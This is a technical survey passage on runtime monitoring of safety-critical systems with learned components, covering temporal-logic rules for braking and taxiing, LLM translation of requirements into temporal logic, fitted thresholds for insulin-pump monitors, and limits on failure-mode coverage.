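This hypothetical trace shows a car approaching a stationary obstacle, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The last three rows are included only for their decelerations, which are needed for the earlier rows.

| Time (s) | Gap $g$ | Deceleration $b$ | $g-42$ | Largest $b-6$ in the next 0.3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
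| 0.0 | 45 | 0 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 2 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 7 | | | |
| 0.6 | 33 | 7 | | | |
| 0.7 | 31 | 7 | | | |

The smallest number in the last column is 1, so the car satisfies the rule over these five instants. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds later, the gap at 0.2 seconds is 1 metre too small, and the deceleration reaches only 2 m/s² by the end of the interval, which is 4 m/s² too low. The larger of −1 and −4 is −1, so the car violates the rule.

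The 1 in the row for 0.1 seconds is a distance in metres and the 1 in the next row is a deceleration, so comparing them makes little sense unless engineers first scale each signal, for example by dividing it by its normal range. The −1 is also misleading, because it measures the shortfall in the gap although the actual fault is late braking.

A worse problem is that the formula also applies to a stopped car. If the car stops safely 5 metres from the obstacle, the gap is still below 42 metres and the deceleration is zero, so the car violates the rule for as long as it stands there. A human reader would not apply the English sentence this way, but a monitor evaluates the formula literally. Replacing 42 with the stopping-distance formula fixes this, because the limit at a standstill then falls to the 2 metres allowed for measurement error. STL permits the replacement because a predicate can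 contain any function of the signals.

A predicate needs a number to compare, and a camera image may not provide a meaningful one. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds predicates from learned representations of what a system perceives. With these predicates, a rule can require, for instance, that a gripper not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The logic is still exact, but the predicates depend on a learned component that can be wrong.

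### What a monitor can decide, and when

A monitor can check "the altitude is never negative" against each new reading. It can detect a violation immediately, but it can never confirm the rule, because the next reading might violate it. A monitor can confirm "the car eventually parks" when the car parks, but it can never rule it out, because the car might still park later. It can neither confirm nor rule out "every request eventually leads to a grant", because another request might follow and a missing grant might still arrive.

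If such a rule has a time limit, a monitor can tell whether it was broken once that time has passed. It can check the braking rule from past data alone by testing, at each instant, whether the gap was too small 0.3 seconds ago and the car has failed to brake hard enough since. But by the time the monitor detects a violation, the car has travelled another 6 metres. If the monitor responds by applying a backup brake, the margin has to include those 6 metres.

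A monitor also needs memory for rules that make it wait for an event. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a rule that a system must grant every request within one second. The monitor has to store the arrival time of each open request, and nothing limits how many can arrive in a second. RTLola, the rule language he describes, rejects such rules so that a monitor can never run out of memory, and offers approximations instead. In one of his examples, a barometer must deliver 9 to 11 readings per second, and RTLola checks this once a second. If successive half-seconds bring 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings, both checks count 10 and pass, although 14 readings arrived during the middle two half-seconds.

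A monitor can also predict instead of waiting. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, argue that monitoring the safety property itself is a mistake in physical systems. A monitor should check that a car can still stop in time, rather than that it is at least a foot away from others. This is similar to checking the safe set in the Simplex architecture.

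Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, apply prediction to a simulated cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead. The controller issues a command once a second, and their enforcer calculates how the gap will change between commands. In one run it blocked an acceleration command at a distance of 79 metres, then inserted a braking command between two samples. The prediction assumes that the car ahead keeps driving at 50 km/h, which it doesn't do in an emergency. Blocking acceleration at 79 metres to protect a 10-metre limit also makes the enforcer much less permissive.

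In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes using language models to predict likely events, such as braking after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. The monitor would ignore unreliable predictions. Ferrando has not tested this, and notes that querying a language model may take too long for driving.

### Choosing a rule language

Several tools turn written rules into a running monitor, and they differ mainly in what engineers have to supply:

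| Tool | What engineers write | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| RTLola, Copilot | Equations over streams of readings | Range checks, counts, averages, comparisons between sensors |
| R2U2 | Temporal-logic formulas and thresholds | Aircraft rules about how long a problem lasts |
| ModelPlex | A model of the control and the physics, with a safety proof | Machines whose motion follows known equations |

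Stream languages are the easiest to learn because they resemble spreadsheets. Each stream is a column that grows as readings arrive, and a formula can refer to earlier rows. In RTLola, a successor to Lola, a complete rule can be as short as `trigger altitude < 0`. A longer rule can compare two speed sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree three times in a row. If two sensors, such as a camera and a radar, report at different moments, RTLola rejects a rule that compares them until the engineer specifies what to do with the older value. NASA's Copilot is a similar language that generates C code with fixed memory use.

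R2U2 is a monitoring system for aircraft that evaluates temporal-logic formulas, typically once or ten times a second, and can also estimate the probable cause of a fault. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, use it on the camera-based taxiing network. One of their rules is meant to raise an alarm when a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. The printed formula is

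$$G\big((|he| > 10^\circ)\;U_{[0,9]}\;(|he| \le 8^\circ)\big)$$

Even specialists can write a formula that doesn't match their intention. Read literally, the formula requires that, at every instant, the heading error either is already at most 8 degrees or stays above 10 degrees until it drops to 8. A steady error of 9 degrees does neither, so the alarm would go off at once. It would also go off as an aircraft recovered smoothly from 12 degrees to 5, because the error passes through 9 on the way. "If the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 or less within nine seconds" is much closer to the intention.

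ModelPlex derives the monitor from a model, so engineers don't write the monitor's formulas by hand. They model the controller and the motion, and prove that the model never reaches the hazard. The derived monitor then checks whether the model could have produced each measured change. Mitsch and Platzer give a toy model in which a quantity can grow but not shrink, so a change from 2 to 3 fits the model but a change from 2 to 1 does not. The safety proof applies to the real machine as long as every change fits. If one doesn't, a fallback takes over.

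Their 2018 paper extends the method to sensors with known error limits and to actuators that follow commands imprecisely. The monitor can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but it detects a departure from the modelled physics only after it has begun. The method also requires a model of whatever might go wrong, and equations of motion do not predict that a network will miss a pedestrian.

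### Computing what a perception network must get right

Instead of modelling the network, engineers can calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a study from NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, do this for the taxiing aircraft. They look for the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft on the taxiway, whatever network produces them:

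1. They divide the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right.
2. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion as machines with a finite number of states. Straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turning more than 35 degrees from it, leads to an error state.
3. They leave out the camera and the network, and allow any estimate at any step.
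4. A program finds every sequence of estimates that could lead to the error state and excludes it.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. A monitor can check the network's output against this assumption step by step. The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the monitor needs only seven. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the model has 92,709 states, the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

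This monitor can catch wrong estimates while observing only the estimates, because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes, so the monitor is in effect tracking the aircraft by dead reckoning. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach without an error. A gust of wind or a slippery patch could put the real aircraft somewhere else, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The Collins team's GPS monitor doesn't have this weakness, provided GPS is available.

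Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated the monitor's permissiveness from error rates measured on 11,108 images. The monitor kept the modelled aircraft safe, but the probability that it would intervene approached 1 as the taxiing run grew longer. That probability rose much more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. Developers can use this calculation to decide whether a network is good enough to be worth monitoring.

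A second version of the assumption includes the aircraft's true position, so it is more useful in testing than on the runway. It shows which errors are harmless. For example, if the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, an estimate of "centre, pointing right" is wrong but acceptable, because the controller will still steer left.

### Drafting rules with language models

Few safety engineers have training in temporal logic, so researchers have tried using large language models to translate requirements into it. A typical prompt contains the requirement, the permitted operators and a few worked examples. The model defines basic statements, such as "the gap is below the limit", and combines them into a formula. A parser then checks the formula's grammar, and in studies, researchers also compare its meaning with that of an expert's formula. Most of these studies use linear temporal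 logic (LTL), a predecessor of STL that has "always" and "eventually" but no measured quantities or times in seconds.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models from 2025, five times each. The share of correct formulas on the first attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. Only two of the 450 formulas had incorrect syntax. Far more formulas left out part of the requirement (32), defined basic statements badly (29) or could be true even when the system broke the requirement (23).

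That last type of error is especially bad for a monitor. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula stated that the override is allowed if neither condition holds. This sounds right but prohibits nothing. If someone uses the override under one of the two conditions, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true and the monitor raises no alarm. Only 17 percent of the translations of this requirement were correct.

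Other studies found similar or worse results. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems when given no examples. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas. Success fell as formulas grew larger and had more layers of temporal operators. The length of the English text predicted success less consistently, so a short requirement isn't necessarily safe to delegate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 percent on open-ended tasks. Newer models will probably do better, but even an error rate of a few percent would matter in a set of a hundred safety rules.

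For STL, Fang and colleagues built a system that detects vague or ambiguous requirements, asks the user for the missing number or intended meaning, and rewrites the requirement before translating it. They compared each resulting formula with a reference formula on sample traces. On two benchmarks, the two formulas agreed on 83 and 85 percent of traces, compared with 58 and 71 percent when Claude 4 Sonnet translated the requirements directly. This is a lenient measure, because a formula that is always false would score 50 percent if half the traces violate the reference formula.

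Their worked example also contains an error. The questions resolved the ambiguity in the English, establishing that once a first signal exceeds 0.2, a second must decrease by 0.5 for the 30 seconds after that crossing. But in the translation to the final formula, the 30 seconds start at time zero, and "decrease by 0.5" has become "stay below 0.5".

### Checking a drafted rule

The simplest check prevents grammatical errors by letting the model choose only symbols that the grammar allows next. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, measured how much this helps small models that a company can run on its own computers. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, adding the grammar to the prompt and enforcing it raised the share of well-formed formulas from 51 to 86 percent, but the share with the right meaning fell from 31 to 27 percent. Adding similar solved examples raised the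 share with the right meaning to 67 percent. On another benchmark, the success rate of their best set-up fell from 75 to 50 percent when they removed stored examples that closely matched the test questions, so a company with unusual requirements should expect a lower success rate.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), the model answers questions with fixed options, such as "Must the robot never go to a certain place?", instead of writing formulas. Ordinary code assembles the formula from the answers, so every formula is well-formed. In one test, the method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model. The model can still choose the wrong option, and the method can't express a requirement that the options don't cover. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed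 Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a program checks the types in each drafted STL rule and returns any errors to the model for repair.

Consistency tests use a solver to look for a sequence of events that satisfies all the rules, and report a conflict if none exists. Andresel and colleagues tried this with three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver correctly found a conflict. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request occurs". This also caused a conflict, which exposed the mistake.

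Without the third requirement, a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two, and the solver reports no problem. Engineers should include at least one rule that requires the system to perform its function, like the Collins team's goal of avoiding unnecessary stops. Even then, a consistency test can't find a wrong rule that agrees with the others, such as the one about the manual override.

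Example traces are better at finding such errors. Schwenger recommends taking recorded or simulated runs, marking when the monitor should raise an alarm, and comparing those marks with its actual alarms. A trace with an override under a prohibited condition would immediately expose the faulty formula, and one with a steady 9-degree heading error would expose the fault in the R2U2 rule. Engineers who can't read temporal logic can still judge whether an alarm belongs at a given moment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* includes comparison with observed behaviour among its checks for generated specifications, along with syntax, types, consistency and a link back to the original requirement.

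These checks help little if the requirement itself is wrong. A language model could translate "brake when the gap is below 42 metres" into a formula that is well-formed, consistent with the other rules and equivalent to what the engineer wrote. But on the slippery road from the earlier example, a car at 72 km/h that is 60 metres from an obstacle can no longer stop in time, even though the robustness at that moment is +18. Example traces can reveal the error only if someone includes a slippery road and marks the alarm where the car has to brake, rather than where the written requirement puts it.

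## Fitting rule thresholds to data: insulin delivery

The 42 metres in the braking rule came from a formula for stopping distance. Such formulas are rare in medicine. How much insulin is too much depends on the person, the last meal and the time of day, so engineers who write rules for insulin pumps have to fit some of the thresholds to data.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes a controller calculates a dose for a pump. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin pushes glucose below that range, which can cause seizures, coma or death within hours. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over years and can kill within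 days if the shortage is severe.

An insulin dose can take up to six hours to absorb fully, and nobody can remove it once the pump has delivered it (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*). A monitor therefore has to judge each command before the pump carries it out, because if it waits until glucose is too low, it can only stop further doses. These systems go wrong in practice. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) counts 92 recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration and 2.73 million adverse event reports over about a decade.

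### Twelve rules for two hazards

*Data-Driven Design of Context-Aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole process from hazards to fitted rules. It starts with two hazards, too much insulin and too little, and uses STPA to find commands (to increase, decrease, stop or keep the current insulin rate) that could lead to either.

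Whether a command is dangerous depends on its context, which the team described with four quantities: glucose, insulin on board (the injected insulin that is still active in the body), and the trend of each. This gave twelve rules in signal temporal logic. One of them has this form, where $BG$ is glucose, $BG_T$ its target, $IOB$ the insulin on board, and a prime marks a rate of change:

$$G\big((BG > BG_T \wedge BG' > 0 \wedge IOB' < 0 \wedge IOB < \beta_1) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{decrease}\big)$$

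In words, the rule is that whenever glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is below $\beta_1$ and falling, the controller must not decrease the insulin.

Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL, $\beta_1$ is 1.1 units, and the controller wants to halve the insulin rate. With three sets of invented readings, the rule gives these results:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin on board (units) | Result |
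|---|---|---|
| 150, rising | 2.4, falling | No alarm, because plenty of insulin has yet to act |
| 150, rising | 0.6, falling | Alarm |
| 150, falling | 0.6, falling | This rule does not apply; another rule, with its own threshold, covers falling glucose |

A monitor that only checked whether glucose was above 180 would not raise an alarm in any of the three cases. The rule raises an alarm in the second case while glucose is still in the normal range, which leaves time to correct the dose.

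### Learning a threshold from runs that went wrong

An expert can write everything in this rule except the value of $\beta_1$. Ordinary patient records don't help much either, because a working controller rarely cuts insulin at such a bad moment. The team therefore used fault injection to produce examples of dangerous commands. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Run a simulated patient with a fault in the controller, such as a glucose value that stops updating.
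2. Check whether glucose later becomes dangerously high or low.
3. If it does, find the moments when the controller gave the command that the rule forbids, and record the insulin on board at each.
4. Choose the threshold that covers these moments with as little room to spare as possible.

Suppose that in four runs with dangerously high glucose, the controller cut the insulin when 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 units were on board. A threshold of 3.0 would cover all four cuts, but it would also forbid many harmless ones. A computer can find a better value by minimizing a total penalty, for example one point for every unit by which the threshold exceeds a recorded value and ten for every unit by which it falls short. The total is 8.9 for a threshold of 3.0, 2.7 for 0.9 and 1.3 for 1.1. The best choice is therefore 1.1, or slightly above it so that the cut at 1.1 units also triggers the rule.

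The weight of ten is a safety decision, although it looks like a technical setting. If both errors carried a penalty of one point per unit, the best threshold would lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the rule would miss at least two of the four dangerous cuts. Safety engineers should therefore review the penalty as carefully as the rule.

Fitting also can't fix a rule with the wrong structure. This rule contains no information about meals, so no value of $\beta_1$ will make it respond to a meal before glucose starts to rise.

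### How well the fitted rules worked

The team tested the monitor on two simulators with ten patient profiles each. It injected 882 faults per patient, for 8,820 runs on each simulator. Zhou and colleagues also use 882 faults per patient in *KnowSafe*, combining three starting times, three durations, seven initial glucose levels and 14 fault settings. The faults freeze a value, shift it, or force it to a maximum or minimum.

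The results use the F1 score, which counts missed hazards and false alarms equally:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of hazards the monitor catches, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of hazards it misses. A monitor that catches 97 of 100 hazards and raises three false alarms scores 0.97.

The fitted rules scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the two simulators, while rules taken from medical guidelines scored 0.73 and 0.41. The comparison gives the fitted rules an advantage, because their thresholds came from the same simulators and fault types that the team used for testing, while the guidelines were for treating patients in general.

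Preventing the hazards was much harder than predicting them. When the monitor was allowed to correct the controller's commands, it prevented only 54 percent of hazards. The rules were a fairly safe way to intervene, since unnecessary corrections caused 8 new hazards, compared with 227 for a monitor that used a decision tree learned from the data without the hand-written rules.

*KnowSafe* offers a plausible explanation for this gap. A rule can show that the controller should increase insulin, but not by how much. In *KnowSafe*, one neural network therefore predicts glucose for the next two hours, and a more accurate one predicts the next half hour. If either predicts a hazard, a planning algorithm looks for a path back to the target that avoids abrupt changes, and another network calculates the doses.

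When Zhou and colleagues replayed 6,545 hazardous runs with this system, it prevented 92.8 percent of the hazards, compared with 50.9 percent for a monitor with rules alone. It raised false alarms in 5.4 percent of 11,095 harmless runs, and its unnecessary corrections caused no new hazards. However, the monitor now consists largely of learned components, which need evidence of their own. Training penalised the networks for breaking the safety rules, but this doesn't guarantee that they will follow them.

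### One threshold for everyone or one for each patient

The 2021 team also compared thresholds fitted to the whole group with thresholds fitted to each patient. For three patients, the group thresholds missed 21 to 28 percent of hazards, while the patient-specific thresholds missed 0 to 2 percent.

The main reason is probably insulin sensitivity, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in a large adult and by 120 mg/dL in a small child. With 1.1 units on board, glucose would fall by 33 mg/dL in the adult and 132 mg/dL in the child, so the same threshold can't suit both.

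Three patients are too few to estimate how often group thresholds fail, but an error of this size in even a few patients is a good reason to personalise the thresholds. The data for this are difficult to get because nobody can give a patient repeated overdoses to find out where the threshold should be. The faulty runs have to come from a simulator fitted to that patient, so the threshold can only match the patient as well as the simulator does.

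Engineers can't simply choose a cautious group threshold in the meantime, because a rule that blocks insulin more readily protects against low glucose but makes high glucose more likely. Venugopalan and colleagues prioritize preventing overdoses, which are the more immediate danger.

A person's sensitivity also changes, for instance during exercise. *KnowSafe* requires new training or calibration whenever the patient's physiology changes, but someone has to notice the change first. Venugopalan and colleagues use a separate rule for this. Write $\Delta G_C$ for the change in glucose that their system calculates from past doses over 30 minutes, and $\Delta G_A$ for the change that actually occurs. Both are negative when glucose falls. The pump may continue as long as

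$$\Delta G_C - \Delta G_A \le 30 \text{ mg/dL}$$

If the system expects a fall of 20 mg/dL and glucose falls by 60, the difference is 40 and the system stops delivering insulin. It resumes delivery if the condition holds again within two hours, and otherwise alerts the user to take over. In 90 days of one person's data, the rule was broken 9 percent of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. The researchers looked at one week in detail and found that exercise had caused all five violations.

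### What the simulations leave out

The 2021 study's results come entirely from simulated patients who ate no meals. This is a serious omission because food is the main reason people need extra insulin. The scenario resembles a night after dinner, so the thresholds may not work at lunchtime.

The team also assumed that the sensor readings were correct, although a false reading would corrupt the input to both the rules and the controller. Zhou and colleagues later tested *KnowSafe* with manipulated readings, adding a detector for them and reconstructing the true values from earlier data. The share of prevented hazards fell from 92.8 to 88.7 percent. This is encouraging, but the detector caught every simulated attack, and one that it missed could do more damage.

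The least obvious limitation is that the training and test runs contained the same types of fault. The scores show that the monitor can recognise new examples of those types, but they don't measure how well it would recognise types that nobody injected.

### Putting a learned controller behind the rules

The 2021 study monitored controllers that were conventional programs. As in the Simplex architecture, the rules can also apply to a neural network, because they refer only to glucose, insulin on board and the command, not how the controller chose the command.

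That leaves open whether the thresholds still fit. A frozen or maximised value is a crude error, while a network might give a long series of doses that are each slightly too high. A good network could also cause false alarms. If it has learned to predict dinner at seven, it will increase the insulin beforehand, and a rule fitted to data without meals will flag the increase as an overdose.

*GlucOS*, which Venugopalan and colleagues last revised in October 2025, limits how much insulin a neural network can deliver early. It assumes that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same amount of insulin in the long run and differ mainly in timing. A simple controller that responds only to current measurements calculates a safe baseline. The network can get ahead of this baseline by at most three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without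 eating. For someone who needs one unit an hour, the limit is three units. If the network is already 2.5 units ahead and its next dose would add one more, the pump delivers only half a unit.

On 21 simulated patients, the network alone kept glucose in range 88 percent of the time. When the researchers multiplied its doses by ten, time in range fell to zero, and they judge that the overdoses would have been fatal. With the limit in place, glucose stayed in range 78 percent of the time under the same tenfold multiplication. When the network worked properly, the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points.

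One person, whom the paper calls Bob, has used the system in daily life since November 2023. In the one week the paper reports with the neural network, his glucose was never too low and was in range 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent under the simple controller. The pump followed the network's command 39.9 percent of the time and the simple controller's 27.1 percent, and the two agreed the rest of the time.

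Any real-world data on a monitored neural network that doses insulin is valuable. But this data covers one person for one week, and an improvement of 0.9 percentage points amounts to about an hour and a half of that week. By July 2025 Bob had replaced the network with a rule-based program, so the longer record provides little evidence about learned controllers.

The team also proved the most critical parts of the code correct and found nine bugs in the process. Seven of them allowed commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose, and none was in the core algorithms. Simple range checks on commands are therefore useful even alongside a sophisticated monitor.

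### When a fixed rule makes control worse

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested monitors around learned controllers. They trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms on one simulated patient per group and tested them on nine others. Seven of the eight lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, and the eighth had already failed on its training patient.

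They then added either a monitor with fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board, or one that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages doses likely to take it out of range. These are the results for two of the algorithms in type 1 diabetes:

| Controller | Monitor | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) | Time in range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 12.4 | 0.3 | 81.7 |
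| CPO | Fixed rules | 1.8 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| CPO | Predictive | 5.5 | 0.2 | 86.9 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 13.3 | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 3.5 | 14.2 | 73.2 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 4.0 | 2.4 | 85.8 |

The fixed rules reduced one hazard but increased the other. They also caused glucose swings, because a strong correction for high glucose can overshoot, and the meal eaten to correct the resulting low then pushes glucose back up.

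In Kwon and colleagues' results for type 1 diabetes, the predictive monitor reduced low-glucose events for all eight algorithms, but high-glucose events rose slightly for four. These results don't support their conclusion that the monitor reduces both hazards for every algorithm. The fixed rules also left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive monitor for all eight. The predictive monitor has the better overall balance, but someone mainly worried about a severe low at night might reasonably prefer the fixed rules.

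The predictive monitor's threshold shows how to derive a margin from prediction error. The team wants to keep glucose above 70 mg/dL, so it sets the limit for predicted glucose at 80. If the prediction is at most 10 mg/dL too high with, say, 95 percent probability, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The guarantee depends on the error estimate, which an unannounced meal can invalidate. The monitor also makes a risky dose less likely rather than blocking it. It suspends its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80 to avoid overreacting to noise, but that range includes values that are already too low.

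The comparison didn't include context rules with fitted thresholds like those from 2021, so it shows only that one set of fixed rules is weak.

### Other ways to restrict a dosing algorithm

Recent designs often combine a complex controller with a few simple limits. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a large language model proposes doses but can't operate the pump. A fixed program reduces any dose that would raise insulin on board above the patient's limit. It also rejects every extra dose when glucose is low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute.

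The paper calls the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations", which is an overstatement. With the example thresholds, a glucose level of 95 mg/dL falling by 1.5 mg/dL per minute doesn't trigger the rejection, though at that rate it will be below 70 in about 17 minutes. The limits also don't prevent doses that are too small.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) checks each dose against both fixed limits and a forecast with an uncertainty range.

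Engineers can sometimes prove a dosing network safe in advance. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a property of an antibiotic-dosing network which implies that the drug level never exceeds the upper limit, however long the treatment lasts. Such a proof removes the need to catch the network's overdoses one by one. It still relies on a model of how the patient's body processes the drug, and a runtime monitor could check whether measured drug levels agree with that model.

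A pump cannot make every correction. If glucose is about to fall too low, the patient has to eat sugar. Venugopalan and colleagues gave six students with diabetes an alert that extrapolates the last 20 minutes of readings 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, the average share of time they spent with low glucose fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. The group was very small. Five of the six adjusted the alert settings to suit themselves, which suggests that alarm thresholds need personalising too.

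### Surgical robots

In surgery, whether a movement is safe depends on the current step of the operation. Opening the gripper is correct when the robot is putting down a needle but dangerous when it is pulling the needle through tissue. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, from 2019, therefore uses the robot's movements to divide a task into subtasks and checks separate limits for each. In recordings of practice tasks, the limits for a given subtask were consistent across operators. Violations led to unsafe events, often with enough time in between to correct the movement.

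No sensor reports the current surgical step, a difficulty that insulin delivery doesn't have. The monitor has to infer the step, and if it gets the step wrong, it applies the wrong limits. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) tries to improve this inference by combining video, movement data and text. It also describes the activity in finer detail than most earlier detectors, which use whole gestures.

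These monitors were mostly for robots that a surgeon controls. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) covers robots that learn from demonstrations, and detects failures using a learned model of how a task should unfold.

Fixed thresholds still suit hazards that don't depend on the step. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that hands objects to a surgeon. A separate supervisor monitors for abnormal forces, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking, and stops the robot until someone outside the system explicitly restarts it. Stopping is sensible when a robot is carrying an instrument across the room, but could be wrong when it is holding a blood vessel.

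### Diagnostic imaging

A network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays outputs a finding, and a doctor decides what to do. A rule of the form "in this context, the controller must not do that" doesn't apply, because there is no command to block and no trajectory to predict.

The obvious alternative rule, "the network must not report a clear lung when the patient has pneumonia", may be impossible to monitor because it depends on a hidden state, whether the patient has pneumonia. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that hidden states can make a property impossible to monitor. The next glucose reading in insulin delivery arrives in five minutes, but confirmation of an X-ray result may take days or never come.

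Rules for imaging therefore have to check whether the network's finding is fit to use. A monitor could check, for example, that:

- the scanner model, body part and patient's age are among those the developers tested
- the image is complete, sharp and correctly exposed
- the finding is anatomically possible, so that a lung nodule lies inside a lung
- the network's confidence is not close to the cut-off between "clear" and "suspicious"

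If a check fails, the monitor withholds the finding and a radiologist reads the image without it. Engineers can fit some of these thresholds much as they would for insulin delivery. They can gradually blur or darken images with known diagnoses and set the quality limit where the network's errors start to increase. These checks do not catch errors the network makes with high confidence on good images of ordinary patients.

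Some imaging software issues a kind of command, such as sorting the radiologists' queue by urgency. A false "clear" can then push a sick patient to the back. A rule can deal with that hazard without access to the correct diagnosis by requiring a radiologist to read every scan within a fixed time, regardless of the network's score.

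## Covering failures the analysis did not foresee

A rule that a radiologist must read every scan within a fixed time works regardless of why the network reported a clear lung. Most of the rules so far are narrower. Each covers a failure mode listed in a table, and the table does not show which failure modes were left out.

Hospitals have checked for failures their analyses missed by comparing their tables with later incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) covers two teams that analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' database held 22 relevant incidents from three years, and nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, although "no dose" is one of the first deviations an analyst would derive from the guide word "no".

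*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) found a similar gap in lung radiotherapy. The team listed 36 failure modes, but 13 of 38 reported incidents matched none of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or appointment problems, and one was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

These shares, 41 and 34 percent, don't apply to neural networks, because both analyses dealt mainly with work done by people. They are also rough, since unreported incidents are missing from both the table and the database. The length of a table doesn't show how complete it is either. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite radiosurgery analyses with anywhere from 86 to 409 failure modes.

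Analysts can at least use incidents to fill gaps afterwards. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their table, and *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked directly to the FMEA database. This works well for frequent, minor failures, but a rare and fatal failure is first reported only after the accident has happened.

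### What "coverage" can mean

Engineers use the word "coverage" for at least three different quantities:

- the share of listed failure modes that have a rule
- the share of hazards that a monitor guards against, whatever their cause
- the share of the component's actual errors that the monitor catches

Suppose a table lists 20 failure modes and 18 of them have a rule, so the rules cover 90 percent of the list. In testing, the network makes 200 errors. Only 120 belong to a listed failure mode, and the rules catch 100 of those, so they cover 50 percent of the actual errors. If a separate rule stops the vehicle before it leaves its lane, that rule covers the hazard of leaving the lane, no matter how many of the 200 errors push the vehicle towards the edge.

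Coverage of the list is the easiest figure to report, because a team can read it off the table, but it is the least informative. Coverage of actual errors is the most relevant, but a team can measure it only on data with known correct answers, and the result depends on the data it chooses.

### Guarding the outcome instead of the cause

A rule that checks for the hazardous outcome doesn't need a list of causes. The Collins team's GPS monitor stops the aircraft near the runway edge whether shadows, worn paint or a programming error caused the network's mistake, and it would do the same for a cause nobody has thought of. The list of hazards still has to be complete, but it is much shorter than a list of causes.

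Such a rule works only if the monitor can observe the outcome early enough to prevent it. A low glucose reading, for example, comes too late to undo an insulin dose.

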